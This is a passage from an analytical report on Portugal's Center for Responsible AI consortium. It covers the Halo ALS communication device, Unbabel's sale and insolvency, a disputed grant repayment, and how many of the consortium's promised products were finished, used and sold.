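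This makes conversation much easier for someone who can barely move, but it limits what they can say. With the headband, the user can only accept or reject what the model suggests. If their pillow has slipped and Halo suggests a milkshake, a glass of water or "no, thank you", they can't write a reply about the pillow. People who can still use an eye tracker can edit a suggestion or write their own. Halo stores their changes to improve later suggestions.

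The same problem affects the reported speed. DailyAI reported that an early Halo prototype produced about 20 words a minute, compared with two for Hawking. But Hawking chose his own words, while a language model generated most of Halo's. A user who accepts a long sentence because it is close enough raises the word rate without saying quite what they meant, and a listener who hears it in the user's own voice may not realise this.

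At the time of the talk, Halo used OpenAI's models to process intimate details of a patient's life, which raised a privacy question that Priberam avoided with PCARE. The Halo team hoped to have its own model soon.

#### From the demonstration to a business

Luís Oliveira, who has since died, lost his speech to ALS in early 2023. In May 2024, he became the first person with the disease to demonstrate Halo, at the United Nations summit AI for Good. Dimas typed a question in Portuguese asking Oliveira how he felt, and Oliveira replied that he was honoured and very excited. This version worked with text, and the team later added the ability to listen. OpenAI's technology recreated Oliveira's voice from an audio message to his wife. He cried when he used it, which the team had not expected.

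In the demonstration, a patient answered questions in front of an audience, with Halo's developers there to help. This couldn't establish how often the suggestions matched what he wanted to say, or how well the device would work at home for months. Pedro said that it worked fairly well but needed maintenance and was not ready for mass production, according to Bustos Iliescu (2024), in *Brain Machine Interface Press Conference at AI for Good Global Summit 2024*. Pedro planned to turn Halo into a separate company within six months.

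Later that year, Halo won an innovation award from the magazine Exame Informática, according to INESC-ID's *Restoring Voices*. By the time of the Mindstone talk, which seems to date from early 2025, families were using Halo and reporting bugs to the team. São João, the hospital in Halo's product pod, didn't have it yet.

In February 2025, Farinha presented a plan to charge €100 a month for Halo, on a slide marked as very much a work in progress. She put the market for ALS in Europe and the United States at 70,000 users and €84 million. The €84 million is what Unbabel would earn in a year if all 70,000 subscribed, so it is an upper limit. The plan was to expand to Parkinson's and other disorders in the second and third years, break even, and then sell Halo to the general public.

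Halo's present status is uncertain. An AI.PT event listing for March 2026 described Dimas as the founder of Halo NeuroAI, so the separate company probably exists, at least in name. Pracher's January 2026 thesis, *Positioning halo for international impact*, examined how Halo could enter the Italian market and expand in Europe. This suggests that Halo's developers still had a business in mind, but neither source is evidence of paying subscribers. In July 2026, Dimas gave Lusa examples of the consortium's successes and didn't mention Halo.

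### The products with little public record

Much less is known about what Emotai, Automaise and Visor.ai made for the project. Neither Henriques and colleagues nor INESC-ID names a product from any of the three companies or describes a test of one. Automaise and Visor.ai sell software that automates customer service, so the consortium's research on multilingual conversation would have suited them. Emotai has worked on headbands that measure brain activity.

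This isn't because their part in the project was trivial. Visor.ai planned to invest €3.02 million, compared with €3.96 million for Priberam, whose product is in use at a hospital.

The retail and tourism products are just as poorly documented. Dimas told Lusa that the consortium had worked in health, retail and tourism, but his examples came from health and law. Farinha's slides show AI products for all three sectors, built on a "National AI Infrastructure" of supercomputers and shared data, but they don't identify the retail or tourism products or show whether Sonae or Pestana had tried any. An automated assistant for Pestana's hotel guests would be an obvious project for Visor.ai or Automaise, but that is a guess.

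The slides group Feedzai with Pestana, Sonae and the hospitals on the market side of the consortium, rather than with the start-ups that were building products. This fits the payment records, which suggest that Feedzai received no money from the Center's grant.

Unbabel's high-risk translation is the only identified product with an obvious use for a drug company. BIAL had hoped for help discovering medicines, but this product could only help with the paperwork for them.

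## How many of the products were finished, used and sold?

In July 2026, Paulo Dimas said the consortium had developed 18 products. There is public evidence of use or sales that year for only three: Sword Health's remote physiotherapy, Priberam's PCARE and NeuralShift's Affine. IAPMEI does not appear to have published a final count of how many of the 21 PPS the consortium completed by its 30 June 2026 deadline.

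### What each count measures

| Date | Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 21 | Products promised | Unbabel |
| June 2024 | 18 | Product pods formed | Henriques and colleagues |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 2 of 21 | PPS completed, none of them Unbabel's | IAPMEI, in Essential Business |
| July 2026 | 18, plus Green Score | Products "with direct applications" | Dimas, in Lusa |

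A PPS is complete when a member has done the work in its contract and IAPMEI accepts the evidence. A product works when it does its job for real users, and it has a market when somebody pays for it. These can happen in any order, so the last two rows don't show a jump from 2 products to 18 in a year. Sword Health had paying customers for remote physiotherapy before the project began. Families were trying Halo by early 2025, when IAPMEI still listed all four of Unbabel's PPS as "ongoing". VdA's guide to using AI might complete a PPS without anyone buying it.

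The count of two makes the consortium's progress look worse than it was, since the members still had a year left and other projects may have been nearly done. But the state didn't wait for finished products before paying. By the end of August 2025, the members had received €37.75 million, almost three quarters of the grant, according to ECO News.

The number of products in 2026, 18, is the same as the number of pods in 2024, so Dimas may have counted one product for each pod. The rest of the 21 could then be Green Score and things like VdA's guide, which have no direct application. If so, the 18 include a product from Unbabel's translation pod, even though Unbabel had stopped operating by then. Dimas described three of the products and didn't say how many of the others had users. The Center had presented six products at its 2024 forum in Porto, according to Empreendedor's *Responsible AI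 Forum 2024 premeia inovação académica*, but companies often present products long before they are ready.

*Agendas Mobilizadoras preveem gerar 8 mil milhões de euros em negócios* (Mendes, 2026) reported that all the PRR's business consortia together had completed 1,087 of their 1,270 PPS. That is 86%, which the article rounds to 90%. At that rate the Center would have finished 18 of its 21, but the national average doesn't show how many it actually finished.

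In August, the economy minister announced that Portugal had fully implemented the PRR, according to Lusa's *Minister confirms Recovery, Resilience Plan 100% implemented* (2026). This also doesn't show whether the center's products were finished. The minister explained that the government had contracted slightly more investment than it needed so that the country could meet its targets even if some projects were late.

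### The sale and collapse of Unbabel

By 2025, Unbabel was losing customers to much cheaper generative AI tools that didn't use human editors. Its turnover fell 45.6% between June 2024 and June 2025, to €8.54 million, according to ECO News' *Sale of Unbabel for “relatively low value” resulted in “total loss”* (2025). The losses were heaviest in customer support, where Unbabel did much of its business. High-risk translation was aimed at customers who might still pay for an editor, but it evidently didn't bring in enough to replace the lost revenue. Unbabel then failed to raise money after an investor withdrew.

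TransPerfect announced the purchase on 22 August 2025. In ECO News' *US company TransPerfect acquires Unbabel*, Vasco Pedro called it a "total acquisition" and a success. But according to TransPerfect's lawyers, Baker Botts (2025), their client bought only Unbabel's AI platform and language models, its customer relationships and "select employees". This left the Portuguese company that held the grant with its debts but without the business that might have paid them. Many of Unbabel's investors lost their entire investment.

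The consortium survived partly because the association had become independent of Unbabel that May. It asked IAPMEI to approve Sword Health as the new leader, and INESC-ID's project sheet from February 2026 lists Sword as leader. Dimas left Unbabel in September 2025 but continued to lead both the association and Halo, which was by then a separate company.

The investment fund Buenavista Equity Partners sued to annul the sale, arguing that the price was far too low. Unbabel filed for insolvency early in 2026, and a court declared it insolvent on 10 March. Pedro told the court that he had been "defeated by Artificial Intelligence". On 2 July, Unbabel's creditors voted unanimously to close and liquidate the company, which owed about €15.5 million and had no employees left, according to Lusa's *Unbabel creditors approve closure, liquidation* (2026).

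TransPerfect (2025), which bought Unbabel, announced that it would add two of Unbabel's tools to GlobalLink, its software for managing multilingual content: TowerLLM, a language model built for translation, and COMET, the quality-scoring model that preceded xCOMET. TransPerfect's co-chief executive, Phil Shawe, told the trade publication Slator that the combined teams would develop TowerLLM further (*TransPerfect buys Unbabel*). The announcement doesn't mention "Translation for High Risk Content", so it is unclear whether TransPerfect still offers that service.

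TransPerfect, an American company, will now earn the income from these tools, although it has an office in Portugal and Pedro expected most of Unbabel's staff to move with the tools. Some of the research remains open to everyone, including xCOMET and Tower+, a set of multilingual language models that Unbabel released in June 2025.

### What happened to Unbabel's grant

After the insolvency, IAPMEI examined documents that Unbabel had submitted to prove it had completed its four PPS. In July, Lusa, citing Jornal de Negócios, reported that Unbabel had met all its commitments but had to return about €1.3 million because its certified spending was below the amount in the contract. A company can complete the work it promised and still have to return part of a grant that was calculated on higher spending.

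IAPMEI claimed the €1.3 million from the insolvent company, and the insolvency administrator accepted the claim. According to Jornal Económico's *Fundador e investidor na Unbabel querem impugnar crédito de 1,3 milhões* (2026), Pedro and Wuessen, a Luxembourg investor and creditor, asked the court to reject the claim. Wuessen argued that no debt existed because IAPMEI had never ordered a repayment or given Unbabel a hearing. Pedro argued that IAPMEI had submitted documents without stating the basic facts behind the debt. He acknowledged a personal interest, since the authorities might pursue him for the money if the company couldn't pay.

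Pedro's filing casts some doubt on the report that Unbabel had met every commitment. He said the projects were mostly complete or at an advanced stage at the time of the insolvency. He had good reason to say they were all complete if they were, so at least one was probably unfinished in March. The deadline was more than three months away, but Unbabel had already sold its technology. According to Pedro, IAPMEI approved all of Unbabel's expenses until the insolvency and first refused a payment afterwards, when it reassessed whether the project could continue. Another member may have finished the work, but neither Pedro nor Dimas named one.

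News reports also disagree about how much Unbabel received. Lusa and Jornal Económico reported €14.1 million in July 2026, while Essential Business reported €13.3 million. Both figures come from the government's spending portal, but from different dates. ECO News found €14.13 million there at the end of August 2025. By 7 August 2026, the amount was €13,288,420 out of a possible €14,826,805, according to Mais Transparência's *Unbabel Unipessoal, Lda* (2026).

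The lower figure is better to use because it is more recent and exact. The government hasn't explained why the total fell by about €840,000. The drop is unlikely to be the repayment that IAPMEI wants, because it is too small and Essential Business was already reporting the lower figure while IAPMEI was still reviewing Unbabel's documents.

If IAPMEI recovers the full €1.3 million, Unbabel's four PPS will have cost the public about €12 million, or €3 million each. IAPMEI may recover less, because Wuessen has a pledge over one of Unbabel's bank accounts that should put Wuessen ahead of the other creditors.

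### Results against the targets

Most of the targets below come from INESC-ID's project sheet. Dimas gave Lusa the patent target and all the results except the grant payments. The total grant and the amount paid come from Mais Transparência.

| Measure | Target | Latest reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Total investment | €77.7 million | €66 million by 31 March 2026 |
| Grant paid out | €51.49 million | €42.71 million by 19 May 2026 |
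| Patents | 20 | 25 |
| Doctorates | About 50 | 45 |
| Master's degrees | About 80 | 94 |
| Skilled jobs | About 215 | No figure given |
| Exports | More than €217 million | No figure given |

Dimas put the investment at 87% of the plan, although €66 million is closer to 85% of the total in the project sheet. He forecast that it would pass 90% once the members had added up their spending to the end of June. That is about average for the 51 business consortia, which IAPMEI put at 90% overall in late June, according to Alves (2026), in *IAPMEI diz que Agendas Mobilizadoras estão a 90% da execução*. The Center had received a larger share of its grant than the consortia as a whole, with 83% paid by May compared with 63%, or about €2 billion of €3.2 billion, by June, according to ECO's *Empresas têm do seu lado 2 mil milhões das agendas mobilizadoras* (2026).

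If Dimas's figure of 25 patents is right, the consortium beat its target of 20. But he described the target as a plan to "file" 20, so some of the 25 may be applications rather than granted patents. He credited Sword Health as their main source. The consortium also exceeded its overall target for degrees but fell slightly short on doctorates, which take longer and contribute more research.

Exports were the main economic promise. The only new figure is from Dimas, who estimated that the products would bring in €39 million of turnover in 2027. Turnover includes sales within Portugal, such as physiotherapy for the national health service, which aren't exports.

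Even if all sales were exports, €39 million a year from 2027 to 2030 would total only €156 million. Sales would have to grow by about 22% a year to reach €217 million over those four years, and by about 32% to reach the launch target of €250 million. Young software companies can grow that fast, but Dimas didn't say how much of the €39 million he expected from exports, or how much from Sword Health. Without the Sword figure, it is hard to tell whether he expected the sales to come from across the 18 products or mainly from one company.

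### How much did the grant cause?

Sword Health is the consortium's greatest success, but also the one that is hardest to credit to the consortium. The company started more than ten years ago, and says it had treated nearly a million people from over 55 countries by June 2026. Its customers included a fifth of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

The €8.4 million that Sword expected from the Center's grant was only part of its recovery money. By March 2026, Sword had been awarded €19.9 million across four PRR projects and had received €17.8 million of it, according to Mais Transparência's *Sword Health, S.A* (2026). The hospital pilots may well have helped Sword reach its national agreement, but the agreement also depended on the government's February 2026 order, which Sword's competitors could use too.

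The evidence for the other products comes mostly from Dimas, whose job is to speak for the consortium. He also led Halo's company, so he had a personal stake in that product. However, he didn't use his July interviews to promote it, and some of what he said can be checked, such as the number of patents and degrees. His figures for productivity, waiting times and turnover are harder to check without data from the hospitals and companies.

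Some evidence supports Dimas's view. The consortium brought new products into public hospitals, which are difficult customers for a small company. Dimas told Lusa that more than €20 million of the €66 million invested was private. The companies therefore risked some of their own money, although the grant required them to. The private share was about 30%, slightly less than the original plan's share of about a third.

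NeuralShift is the best example of a company the Center may have changed, since Dimas credits VdA's involvement for the company's expansion. But demand for AI in legal work has grown in many countries, so NeuralShift might have found customers anyway.

A fair test would compare the members with similar start-ups that applied for PRR money and didn't get it. A simpler test would list what each product could do in 2021 and what the grant added. IAPMEI should have much of the information for that, since it had to check what the members delivered.

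Dimas blames public tenders for the fact that more of the products haven't sold. In Lusa's *State calls for tender not aimed at startups* (2026), he called them "a curse that haunts us" because the state designs most of them for large consultancies, especially in health. A start-up could therefore complete a successful hospital trial and still have no realistic way to sell its product to the hospital. This explanation is plausible, and Sword, the company that reached national scale in the health service, was already large.

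But the explanation only covers public customers. Sonae and Pestana are private companies that joined the consortium to try its products, and they can buy software without a public tender. If the retail and tourism products worked well, those two companies would have been the easiest first customers, yet Dimas named neither among his successes. He told Lusa that products "have to survive the reality of use" or die, and for most of the 18 there is no public evidence yet that they have survived it.
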